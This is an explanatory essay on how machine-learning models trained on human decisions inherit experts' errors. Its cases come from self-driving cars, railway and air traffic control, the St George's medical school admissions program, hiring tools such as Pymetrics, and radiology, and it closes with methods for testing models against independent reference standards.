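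Speeding is more plausible as a learned habit, because so many people do it. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis speed through active school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the file contains four incidents and no crashes, and that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. There is again no evidence about what caused the alleged behavior.

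Imitation could produce this violation even if no driver had committed it. Suppose the limit outside a school is 20 miles per hour while children are arriving and leaving, and 35 at other times. Every driver drives at exactly the limit, and a tenth of the recordings come from the restricted hours. A network that can't tell which limit applies will learn to drive at about 33.5 miles per hour all day. It will then speed past the children because it lacks information that the drivers had.

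Tests in Belgium and Denmark suggest that Teslas can have trouble reading and following speed limits, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. The Swedish outlet also reports that Tesla, which is seeking EU approval, has promised that its cars won't exceed the limit by more than 10 percent. That cap would restrain speeding whether it came from a learned habit or an engineer's badly chosen setting, but it wouldn't help a car that has the wrong limit.

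Driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, have passed school buses displaying flashing red lights, sometimes after first slowing or stopping. Waymo issued a software fix in late 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA is reviewing happened afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA opened the query into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November 2026 and has not yet determined the causes. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. No public evidence shows that the cars learned this behaviour from human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses illegally.

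### When small mistakes compound

A driving model can also fail when the drivers it imitates made no mistakes. As the first section described, a clone's small mistakes can carry it into situations that the expert's recordings don't cover. If the model steers slightly too far left, the car's position changes, and so does the view of the road that the model must respond to next. An inspection model doesn't have this problem, because a wrong verdict on one shaft doesn't change the next shaft.

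Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let a journey consist of $T$ decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ drives. The expert is $\pi^*$ and the clone is $\hat\pi$. If the clone disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in situations drawn from the expert's own driving, then

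$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the clone can make its first mistake. The other comes from the steps after that mistake, because a clone in situations unlike its training data may go wrong at every one of them.

Suppose a car makes ten steering decisions a second for a minute, so $T$ is 600, and the clone errs once in 10,000 decisions. If each error affected only one step, the car would spend an average of 0.06 steps per minute out of its lane. If it never recovered from its first error, the average would be about 18 steps, and the bound allows up to 36. In either case, the clone would score 99.99 percent on a test that compares it with the expert on recorded situations.

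The standard remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes it as the interactive extension of behavioural cloning. Developers train a clone as usual, let it drive, and record the situations it gets into. They then ask the expert what she would have done in each situation, add her answers to the existing data, retrain on everything, and repeat. The training data now include examples of how to steer back from the edge of the lane.

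Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and showed that, with enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on the situations that the clones themselves encountered over $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The last term doesn't grow with the length of the journey. If the expert can always recover within two seconds, $u$ is at most 20, and with the same error rate as before, the middle term is 1.2 steps instead of 36. But $\varepsilon_N$ may well be larger than $\varepsilon$, because recovering is harder to learn than staying in the middle.

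Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a human steered a kart around a track with a joystick. Clones trained on the human's laps kept falling off the track, even with more laps to learn from. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the policy never fell off.

Both bounds contain $J(\pi^*)$, so they limit only how much worse the clone can be than the expert it copies. Suppose the expert follows other cars with a gap of one second when two would be safe. A simple clone might drift to half a second and crash. During DAgger the expert corrects that drift, but only back to one second. Each round therefore adds examples of the same bad habit in a wider range of situations, which makes the clone better at reproducing it.

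### Copying the wrong cue

A clone sometimes copies the expert's actions without learning the reasons for them. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) call this causal misidentification in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Their main example is a driver who brakes for pedestrians in a car with a brake light on the dashboard. If the camera can see the dashboard, the model may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded braking very well, but only because the driver's braking turns on the light. When a model that has learned this rule drives on its own, it may not brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until it brakes.

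Using the driver's previous action as an input causes the same problem. Suppose a driver makes 600 decisions in a minute and starts or stops braking six times. A model that repeats her last action matches her 594 times, or 99 percent, and is wrong only at the six moments when she changes what she is doing. Once the model is driving, the previous action is its own, so it never starts braking.

De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the player's previous action to the screen of several video games. Despite the extra information, clones that could see the previous action played worse than clones that couldn't. The newsvendor's clone also did worse when it could see last week's demand, but that was because it copied a real mistake, whereas the driver in the dashboard example makes none.

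So causal confusion isn't an inherited error, and correcting labels that are already right won't fix it. Breaking the link between the cue and the action does help. De Haan and colleagues trained one policy that could work with different subsets of the inputs. They then found the right subset either by running versions of the policy and scoring the results or by asking the expert about situations where the versions disagreed. DAgger can also help break the link, because when the clone fails to brake for a pedestrian, the expert labels the situation "brake" even though the light is off.

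This could explain a car that stops at a red light and then drives through it. The network might have learned to set off when the car in the next lane does, since that usually predicts when drivers set off. But the car would behave the same way if it had misread the signal, and NHTSA's public documents don't show which explanation is right.

### Adding penalties to imitation

Asking an expert to label thousands of near-crashes is expensive, and letting a half-trained car find them on real roads is dangerous. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), at Waymo, created synthetic examples instead. They had about 30 million examples of human driving for *ChauffeurNet*, equivalent to about 60 days of driving, but found that imitation alone wasn't enough. They shifted recorded cars off their paths and generated smooth routes back. They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and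 in some training examples they switched off the imitation term so that the network learned from the penalties instead. In half of the examples, they hid the car's recent motion from the network to discourage it from continuing that motion.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions in simulation and learns from a numerical reward. They used more than 100,000 miles of urban driving data and a simple reward that penalized collisions and leaving the road. Imitation alone did well in easy situations that the recordings covered thoroughly. In the most difficult situations, the combined method reduced failures by more than 38 percent.

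These penalties address inherited errors only if the reward covers them. In the stop-sign example, the imitation term pulls the car towards 3.4 miles per hour at the line. Suppose the developers also charge $\lambda$ for each mile per hour, so the model minimises

$$(v - 3.4)^2 + \lambda v.$$

The best speed is $3.4 - \lambda/2$ miles per hour. With $\lambda = 4$ the car still rolls through at 1.4 miles per hour, and it stops only once $\lambda$ reaches 6.8. A penalty for collisions doesn't change this speed at an empty junction, because no collision can occur there. A company could therefore cut its crash rate substantially while its model still makes every rolling stop it learned from the company's drivers.

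More recent work relies more on trial and error. *RAD* (2025) trains a driving policy by reinforcement learning in realistic digital reconstructions of streets and reports a collision rate one-third that of methods based on imitation. But it keeps an imitation term to make the driving more human, and its reward also penalises departures from the expert's path, so the policy can still pick up the expert's habits through both. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that learns alongside a simulator and a "critic" that evaluates its driving. Gao and colleagues describe the same mixture in robotics generally, where training experience comes from demonstrations, simulated interaction and feedback from real execution.

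*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes a policy trained without any human driving. The policy learned by driving 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation among copies of itself, then achieved leading results on three driving benchmarks. Such a policy can't inherit a rolling stop from a human driver, but it can still learn one if its designers' reward favours saving two seconds over obeying the stop sign, a mistake similar to Tesla's original one of 2022.

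### Railway emergencies

Unlike car companies, railways may have almost no serious emergencies to record, because they are so rare. Ushurov (2024), in *Methods and Algorithms for Training Neural Networks Based on Expert Knowledge*, proposes inventing emergencies and asking an expert about them.

First the expert describes a typical example of each class of situation. A computer then generates random variations, starting close to those examples and gradually moving further away. Each variation is a set of numbers, which the computer displays as a picture, such as a panel of instrument readings, and the expert assigns it to a class. A neural network learns from these classified examples. Ushurov argues that this captures knowledge the expert can't put into words, because classifying the pictures is close to her real job. He calls the trained network a cast of her mental model.

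A network trained on an expert's classifications also learns her errors. If she underestimates how far chlorine spreads from a ruptured tank wagon on a still day and classes such leaks as minor, the network will do the same. The computer made up the leaks, so there are no real outcomes to check her answers against. Ushurov's formula for how many examples to generate includes a permissible error, but because the expert supplies the answers, this is the error in reproducing her classifications. To find out whether she is right, the railway would need a reference standard, such as a physical model of how the gas disperses.

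The method also lets the expert skip a situation that she finds hard to classify, and the computer generates others until she can answer. That probably keeps some guesses out of the data, but it also removes cases in which an operator would most want help. Suppose she skips 150 of every 1,000 situations, and the network is right on 95 percent of the kind she answers and half of the kind she skips. A test that uses only her answers would show 95 percent accuracy. In real emergencies, where operators can't skip the hard cases, accuracy would be about 88 percent if the mix of cases were the same.

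A later step evens out the coverage of the data by thinning crowded regions, but only where all the labels agree. If the expert has put a whole region into the wrong class, her labels there all agree, so thinning can remove some of the wrong labels but doesn't correct the rest.

Ushurov concludes that the work confirms his hypothesis that a network can learn to classify well from an expert's decisions. He doesn't report how many examples the expert classified, how often the network agreed with her, or any independent measure of whether their decisions were good. So the paper describes how to build such a system but isn't evidence that one works. Ushurov also leaves combining several experts to future research, and a network trained on only one expert gets her personal biases in full. He suggests extracting the decision boundary or a set of logical rules from the network, which could help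 to expose those biases. A colleague would find it easier to challenge a rule that classifies a large chlorine leak as minor than a long list of individual answers.

### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers often solve the same problem in different ways. If two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, one controller may turn the first aircraft left and another may turn it right. Both can be safe, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that either controller made an error.

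Disagreement between controllers can still ruin a model that learns from all of them. Suppose half the controllers avoid a conflict by turning the aircraft 20 degrees left and half by turning it 20 degrees right. A model trained to minimize squared error learns the average, which is to fly straight on into the conflict, although no controller chose that. Averaging did remove noise from the newsvendor's orders, because an order between two reasonable orders is usually reasonable too.

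A model that chooses the most common action avoids this, and so does a separate model for each controller. Van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2020) explored the second option in *Toward Individual-Sensitive Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained networks on individual participants' commands in simulated traffic, using images that show which speeds and headings would lead to a conflict. The drawback is that a model of one controller will copy her biases, such as a habit of turning aircraft much further than necessary, with no other controllers' decisions to offset them.

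Developers accept that drawback because controllers may reject advice that doesn't suit their way of working. Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2014) tested this in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* Sixteen controllers resolved conflicts in a simulator. Later they saw the same conflicts again, disguised so that they wouldn't recognise them, along with advice they believed came from a computer. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, rated them higher and responded to them faster.

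The replayed solutions stand in for a perfect imitation of each controller, though no trained model was involved. The result suggests that controllers may be willing to use such a system but may also miss its mistakes, because a controller who turns aircraft too far will tend to approve of a model that does the same. In air traffic control, a simulator can at least provide measures that don't depend on the controller's approval, such as how close the aircraft came to each other and how many extra miles they flew.

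## What has happened in medicine, hiring and admissions?

The clearest documented case of an inherited error comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s its vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, began writing a program to take over the first round of student selection. Staff read some 2,000 application forms a year and turned down about three-quarters of the applicants without an interview. About 70 percent of those interviewed got an offer, so the first round removed far more people than the second.

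### St George's Hospital Medical School

*A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes how Franglen built the program. He wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies in how staff selected applicants. He analysed how the selectors chose, wrote rules to do the same, and adjusted the rules until, by 1979, the program's scores had a correlation of 90 to 95 percent with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

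The label was therefore the panel's decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, calls the old admission files the program's training data. That is right in substance, although Franglen seems to have fitted the program himself rather than using a learning algorithm. The 1979 comparison measured how closely the program matched the panel's decisions, so it couldn't show whether the panel had picked the right people. An outcome label, such as final examination results, would have existed only for applicants the school had admitted.

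Although the application form didn't ask about race, the program used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that later investigated the school, found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three on average, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*.

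Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect on a single applicant. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), he recalls asking an administrator to change the sex and ethnicity on a form that was already on the screen. As a white man, the applicant scored 19. As a non-Caucasian woman, the same applicant scored 37, and the higher score meant rejection. IEEE Spectrum describes the program as taking points off, whereas on Collier's account it must have added them, but the sizes agree. The gap between Collier's two scores is 18, which is 15 plus 3. (The three points were an average, so the exact match may be partly luck.)

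A fixed penalty changes the result only for applicants near the cut-off. Suppose the program rejects anyone who scores above 30. A non-Caucasian woman whose record gives her 10 points ends up with 28 after the 18-point penalty and still gets an interview, while one whose record gives her 35 would be rejected even without it. Only those whose records give them between 12 and 30 points lose an interview because of the penalty. Lowry and Macpherson report that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or racial origin. If the school had interviewed those 60 and made offers at its usual rate, about 42 of them would have received one.

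Several people had a chance to stop the program earlier. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, complained that the program discriminated, and his manager told him to keep this confidential. IEEE Spectrum describes an internal review that noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured the reviewers that the rules came from past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Many staff regarded the program as unquestionable.

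Collier knew none of this, but he had been writing to the dean about a handwritten number on applicants' forms. In November 1986 he happened to pass the room where Evans was using the program and saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. When he told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." The next day Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission. Its report, published on 25 February 1988, found that the school had discriminated. According to a minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *St George's medical school*, the school accepted the allegations as proven and revised its admissions procedures. It also offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

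Lowry and Macpherson thought the program had inherited its bias, and wrote that it was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The program's close agreement with the panel is weaker support for this than it looks. IEEE Spectrum reads the 1979 result as agreement on 90 to 95 percent of applicants, which is a different measure from a correlation. Even on that reading, the two disagreed about 5 to 10 percent of applicants. The 60 people refused an interview because of sex or race were only 3 percent of applicants, so all of them could have been among the disagreements. The program might therefore have passed the same test even if Franglen had invented the racial penalty himself.

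The way he built the program is better evidence, because he modelled its rules on the panel's choices and said they came from past admissions. Collier and Burke had recently published an article accusing several other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection, so the bias was probably not confined to one program. St George's had a larger share of students with non-European names than some of its neighbours, 12 percent compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School, though Lowry and Macpherson point out that such figures show little without knowing who applied.

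The 1979 trial could have shown more directly whether the program copied the staff's bias. Staff graded that year's applicants themselves, so someone could have compared the grades they gave to people with equal records and different names. A staff penalty of about 15 points would mean the program copied it, while a penalty of 5 points would mean that most of the program's penalty came from Franglen's rules.

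Adjusting the rules to match the panel's decisions gave him no reason to remove the penalty. If the panel would have refused the same 60 people, a fairer program would have agreed with it on 3 percent fewer applicants and so would have looked worse. This is an example of the theorem on decision labels, since a program that fits a biased panel more closely also copies its bias more closely.

### Amazon's hiring tool

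In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program for scoring job applicants' CVs. The program had learned from CVs sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" or came from graduates of two women's colleges.

The statistician Thomas Lumley responded with a mock interview that appears to be about Amazon until the last lines reveal that it describes St George's. A common explanation of the Amazon case is that the program was biased against women because few of them had applied. In the interview, Lumley (2018) says that such a model should predict the probability of acceptance, which depends on human bias but not on how many men and women apply.

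Suppose 1,000 men and 100 women apply to a company, and it hires a tenth of each. A model that compares the people hired with the people rejected finds no difference between the sexes. If the company instead hires a tenth of the men and a twentieth of the women, the model learns that women are half as likely to be hired as men. If the women were as good as the men, the model has inherited the company's error.

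But engineers can also train a model to recognise people who resemble past hires, without comparing those hires with the rejected applicants. In the first example, 91 percent of those hired are men. When they are compared with a general population that is half women, being a man looks like a qualification, even though the managers treated everyone equally.

The Reuters account of Amazon's hiring program is good evidence that the program penalised women, but much weaker evidence that it learned to do so from recruiters' mistakes. That depends on which label the program was trained to predict, which is unclear from the account.

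### Pymetrics

A much larger study of hiring raises the same problem. Pymetrics screens job applicants for other firms using online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model then recommends each applicant or doesn't. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

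The label here is whether someone already works in the role. For each client, Pymetrics collects the game results of at least 50 current employees as positive examples and uses random profiles from its database as negative ones. This label mixes human decisions with outcomes, because current employees are people whom the firm once decided to hire and who have since stayed. The employer also chooses which of them serve as examples. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), the researchers say such tools are built to capture opaque qualities like "fit".

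US regulators look more closely at a hiring procedure that shows adverse impact, meaning that it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90 percent of the highest, so the company passes the four-fifths test. But differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals, just as the newsvendor's biases on two products canceled out in her average order, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately.

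The table gives their results by type of job, after a correction that limits false alarms from testing hundreds of positions at once. It includes only positions for which at least 30 applicants stated their race.

| Type of job | Positions with adverse impact on Black applicants | Positions with adverse impact on Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 5 of 34 (14.7%) | 0 of 36 |
| Business and finance | 16 of 115 (13.9%) | 10 of 140 (7.1%) |
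| Computing and mathematics | 8 of 48 (16.7%) | 7 of 61 (11.5%) |
| Architecture and engineering | 2 of 8 (25.0%) | 1 of 10 (10.0%) |
| Legal | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 1 of 12 (8.3%) |
| Sales | 2 of 64 (3.1%) | 1 of 68 (1.5%) |
| Office and administrative support | 3 of 41 (7.3%) | 2 of 43 (4.7%) |
| Other classified jobs | 0 of 26 | 1 of 28 (3.6%) |
| Unclassified | 44 of 425 (10.4%) | 24 of 485 (4.9%) |
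| All | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |

The highest percentages for Black applicants, in engineering and law, are based on two positions each. The figures for computing and for business and finance are more reliable, as is their contrast with sales. More than half of the positions have no job classification, which limits any comparison between occupations. For Hispanic and white applicants, the share of positions with adverse impact was below 1 percent.

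Some of the affected positions were popular, so they account for a larger share of applications than of positions. About 26 percent of applications from Black applicants and 15 percent of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact on the applicant's own group. If the models for those positions had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. The true numbers are probably higher, because about 62 percent of all applicants did not report belonging to any of the four groups.

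### Why the Pymetrics disparities may not be inherited

Bommasani and colleagues do not identify the cause of these differences, and a made-up example shows why it can't be determined from the recommendations alone. Suppose people play one of the games either fast or slowly, and speed has no bearing on the job. In group X, 60 percent play fast, and in group Y, 40 percent do. A firm's staff is 90 percent X and 10 percent Y, so 58 percent of them play fast. The comparison profiles come from a database that is half X and half Y, so 50 percent of those people play fast. A model trained on equal numbers of employees and comparison profiles learns that a fast player is slightly more likely to be an employee. It recommends every fast player and no slow ones, so it recommends 60 percent of applicants from X and 40 percent from Y. The ratio is 0.67, which is below four-fifths.

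The model would be the same whether the staff are 90 percent X because managers kept turning down good candidates from Y or because few people from Y lived nearby or applied. In the first case, the model has inherited the managers' bias. In the second, the managers made no mistake, and the disparity comes from comparing the staff with a database whose members differ from the firm's applicants.

Chance could also contribute. In a sample of 50 employees, a trait with a true share of 58 percent can easily turn up in 51 or 65 percent, so some models will favour irrelevant traits, which would be a fitting error. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation, because such errors should hurt white applicants too, and adverse impact on them appeared in only 0.5 percent of positions.

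Pymetrics also says it tries to remove such disparities from every model before use. In a study the company funded, outside researchers found that the seven models they inspected were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. The disparities, whatever their cause, therefore occurred despite a deliberate attempt to prevent them.

To show that a hiring model inherited a bias from human decisions, researchers would need to know which employees were used as examples, whom the firm had turned down, and how well both groups would have done the job. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality or of the models' validity. Cowgill's field experiment on résumé screening provides stronger evidence in this respect, because the company he studied interviewed some candidates whom its screeners would have rejected.

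### One vendor, many employers

If managers at different firms make different mistakes, a good applicant whom one of them wrongly rejects may succeed with another. This is less likely when the firms all screen applicants with models from a single company. The Pymetrics records show that the company stores an applicant's results for 330 days and reuses them, and that 12 of its games are the same for every position. A bad result in one of those games can therefore hurt a person's applications to several firms.

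Of the applicants who applied to four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none of them. The models reject 41.8 percent of applications on average, so if the decisions were independent, about 3 percent of these applicants would be rejected all four times. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected every time, compared with about one in 6,000 if the decisions had been independent. These comparisons are rough because rejection rates vary by position. Bommasani and colleagues account for this and still find more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

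They ran the same calculation on an earlier experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected by every employer matched what would be expected if employers decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because those jobs were all entry-level and the researchers had to decide which invented applications to count as the same person. Even so, the result suggests that the clustering comes from shared screening rather than from some applicants being weak.

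Bommasani and colleagues had the company run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so nobody was shut out entirely. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs each person might plausibly have applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The study can show that the models' decisions were correlated but not that they were wrong, because it is unknown whether the people who kept failing would have been good employees.

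### Expert opinion as "ground truth" in a hospital

In medicine, the label is often a specialist's reading of an image, which developers commonly call "ground truth". For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf observed 23 medically trained managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital between January and November 2019, as they evaluated five AI tools for possible adoption. Each tool had a high accuracy score, based on labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations in the hospital's own trials.

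The usual score for such tools is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case labelled "diseased" than to one labelled "healthy". A tool that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Like the agreement count for the shafts, the AUC does not take the true condition into account.

Suppose a tool agrees with the experts' labels on 95 of 100 scans, and the labels themselves are right on 85. The tool is right on 90 scans if the experts are wrong in all five disagreements, but on only 80 if the experts are right in all five. In either case, the seller can truthfully report 95 percent agreement with the experts.

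Some of the hospital's tools did tasks that have no firm answer. One estimated the age of a child's skeleton from an X-ray of the hand, an estimate doctors use to manage growth disorders. Radiologists do this by finding the closest match in an atlas of reference images. They use different atlases, disagree with each other, and give different answers when they see the same X-ray again. Another tool outlined the regions of a brain tumour. For this task too, Lebovitz and colleagues found several methods in use that gave inconsistent results.

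A tool trained on labels like these can do badly in a new hospital without having inherited a mistake. Suppose one atlas gives ages six months higher than another. A tool trained and tested on readings from the first atlas could score excellently, but doctors who use the second would find its estimates six months too high for every child. The two groups follow different standards, and an X-ray can't show which atlas is better for deciding a child's treatment.

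The managers also found an explanation in what the labels leave out. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish an expert's "know-what", the answer she writes down, from her "know-how", the way she reaches it and deals with her doubts. A radiologist who is unsure about a mammogram may order an ultrasound or look at the patient's history. The tools learned only from written answers, so they neither had this extra information nor learned to look for it. In the first section's terms, this is a missing input rather than an inherited error, although either can produce a wrong diagnosis that matches an expert's label.

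The study therefore shows that a tool can agree closely with experts and still perform poorly, but it doesn't link particular wrong diagnoses to particular wrong labels. Accurate labels also mattered more because US rules at the time required a "frozen" model that did not keep learning in use, and any improvement needed new approval.

### Where a later answer exists

Breast screening differs from bone age assessment because biopsies and later records can show who had cancer. Lebovitz and colleagues cite estimates that radiologists miss up to 12 percent of US breast cancers at the first mammogram, and that fewer than half of the women called back for more images have cancer.

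Whether a model would also miss those cancers depends on why radiologists missed them. Suppose developers train it on radiologists' decisions about which women to call back, and the radiologists don't call back 12 of every 100 women with cancer. If the misses are lapses that most radiologists would avoid on most days, the majority effect tends to remove them. If the 12 have a kind of tumour that nearly all radiologists mistake for normal tissue, the model copies the mistake. Both models might agree equally well with the recorded decisions. Biopsy results alone wouldn't expose the difference, because they are selective labels that rarely exist for women who aren't called back.

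Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on a standard scale. Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients whose knees have the same grade, which can make the extra pain seem to come from something outside the knee. Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on knee X-rays, using the pain each patient reported as the label rather than the radiologist's grade.

The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, while the network's predictions accounted for 43 percent. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 points among patients with the same prediction. Since the network received only the image, the X-rays must have contained information related to pain that the grades left out.

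Training a network to reproduce the grades would not have rewarded it for learning that information. The network could have matched the radiologists perfectly and still underrated the problems in the same patients' knees. This could happen even if the radiologists made no slips, because a doctor who applies the scale exactly as written leaves out whatever the scale omits. The study is strong evidence of an error that experts share and that a model could inherit, although its own network shows how to avoid it.

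Reported pain has weaknesses as a label too. Groups may differ consistently in how they describe the same pain. An X-ray can contain clues to a patient's age, weight or race, so a network might predict pain partly from those traits. The comparison is still useful because patients don't use the radiologists' grading scale to judge their pain, so their reports are unlikely to contain the same omission.

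## How can a model be tested when right answers can be established?

As the radiology example showed, close agreement with experts only sets limits on a model's accuracy. If an inspector judges 90 percent of shafts correctly and a model agrees with her on 95 percent, the model's accuracy can be anywhere from 85 to 95 percent, depending on how often the model is right when they disagree.

When a model agrees with an expert more often than the expert is right, some of that agreement must be on wrong answers. The inspector is wrong on 10 percent of shafts and the model disagrees with her on only 5 percent, so it must repeat at least half of her mistakes. If a vendor's model agrees 99 percent of the time with experts who are right 90 percent of the time, it repeats at least nine-tenths of their errors.

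### Sorting the cases into four cells

To learn more, someone has to establish the right answer for each test case without relying on the inspectors, then sort the cases by whether the model, the inspectors, both or neither got them right. For 1,000 shafts that a technician has measured with a stylus, the result might look like this.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector right | 880 | 20 |
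| Inspector wrong | 30 | 70 |

Of 1,000 shafts, the inspector is right on 900, the model is right on 910, and they agree on 950. The model is slightly more accurate overall, but the errors it inherited are among the 70 shafts that both got wrong. The 20 that only the model got wrong point to fitting errors or missing inputs, and the 30 that only the inspector got wrong are mostly lapses that training averaged out.

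If the expert and the model made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on about 9 shafts (10 percent of 9 percent of 1,000). Both were wrong on 70, which is far too many for coincidence, but some of these shafts may simply be hard to judge. Sorting the 70 by type and by direction of error can help identify the cause. If 60 of them are polished shafts that should have passed, the most likely cause is glare from the lamp. When decisions are numbers, an error counts as shared only if the two wrong answers are similar. If the best order is 225 and the manager orders 180, a model that orders 183 shares her error, while a model that orders 270 has made a different one.

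The table can also make inherited errors look like fitting errors. If inspectors reject a certain kind of good shaft 60 percent of the time, a model trained on their verdicts always rejects it because of the majority effect. Of 100 such shafts in the test, 60 fall in the cell where both the inspectors and the model are wrong. The other 40 fall in the cell where only the model is wrong, although it learned to reject them from the inspectors. It is safer to have several inspectors judge each test shaft separately, without seeing the model's answer, and to use their most common verdict.

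To show that the model got a mistake from the experts, someone also has to change what the experts' records say and see whether the model follows. This is easy with a language model that reads past cases before it decides a new one. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), researchers gave models three earlier cases and changed only the recorded decisions, from "deny" to "approve". Approvals of the new case rose in every model and under every policy tested, even where a model had given the same answer twice without any past cases. On 32 such cases per model, the change raised approvals by 28 percentage points for Luna and 31 for Haiku, though with samples this small the true effects could be much smaller or larger. One experiment used cases with a computed answer, where a model that follows the recorded decisions away from that answer is clearly making a mistake.

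### Where the right answers come from

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that biased labels are impossible to detect from observational data alone, so a reference standard has to include information from outside the experts' records.

Later outcomes can show whether a judgement was right. A plant that makes pump shafts, for example, can record each shaft's serial number and check after two years which pumps have failed. This costs little per shaft, but by the time the results arrive, the plant may have changed its steel supplier or its inspectors. A sound shaft can also fail for other reasons, such as somebody forgetting to oil the pump. The decision itself can also change the outcome. If a doctor correctly judges that a patient is about to have a stroke and treats him, he may stay well, which makes her judgement look like a false alarm.

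**Physical inspection or biopsy.** A technician measures a sample of shafts, including some from the scrap bin, without knowing what the inspector or the model decided. This gives an answer within days and covers rejected parts as well as accepted ones. It takes skilled labour, and some checks destroy the part. In medicine, a biopsy can hurt the patient, so doctors can't take biopsies from healthy people just to test software. Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, a researcher on the hospital study, recommends in an article for Warwick Business School that developers check scans for malignant tumours against later biopsy results. A pathologist still has to interpret the biopsy, but examines tissue under a microscope and so is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a radiologist looking at a scan.

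Even a good instrument makes random errors, and these can make correct judgments look like inherited errors. If the stylus gives the wrong answer for 2 percent of shafts, about 18 of the 880 that the inspector and the model both judged correctly will seem to be shared mistakes. Measuring the apparent shared mistakes again removes most of the false ones and takes far less work than measuring all 1,000 shafts twice.

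For ordering, scheduling and routing, an analyst can write down the costs and constraints and have software compute the best decision. The same calculation can then check thousands of decisions with little extra work. But its answer can be wrong if the costs are wrong or incomplete. In the newsvendor example, the best order was 225 and the manager's average was 180, so her bias was 45 units. Suppose the firm also pays 2 to dispose of each unsold unit, which she knew and the analyst didn't. The best order is then 193, and her bias is only 13. The analyst should repeat the calculation with every plausible set of costs, and count a decision as a mistake only if it is wrong under all of them.

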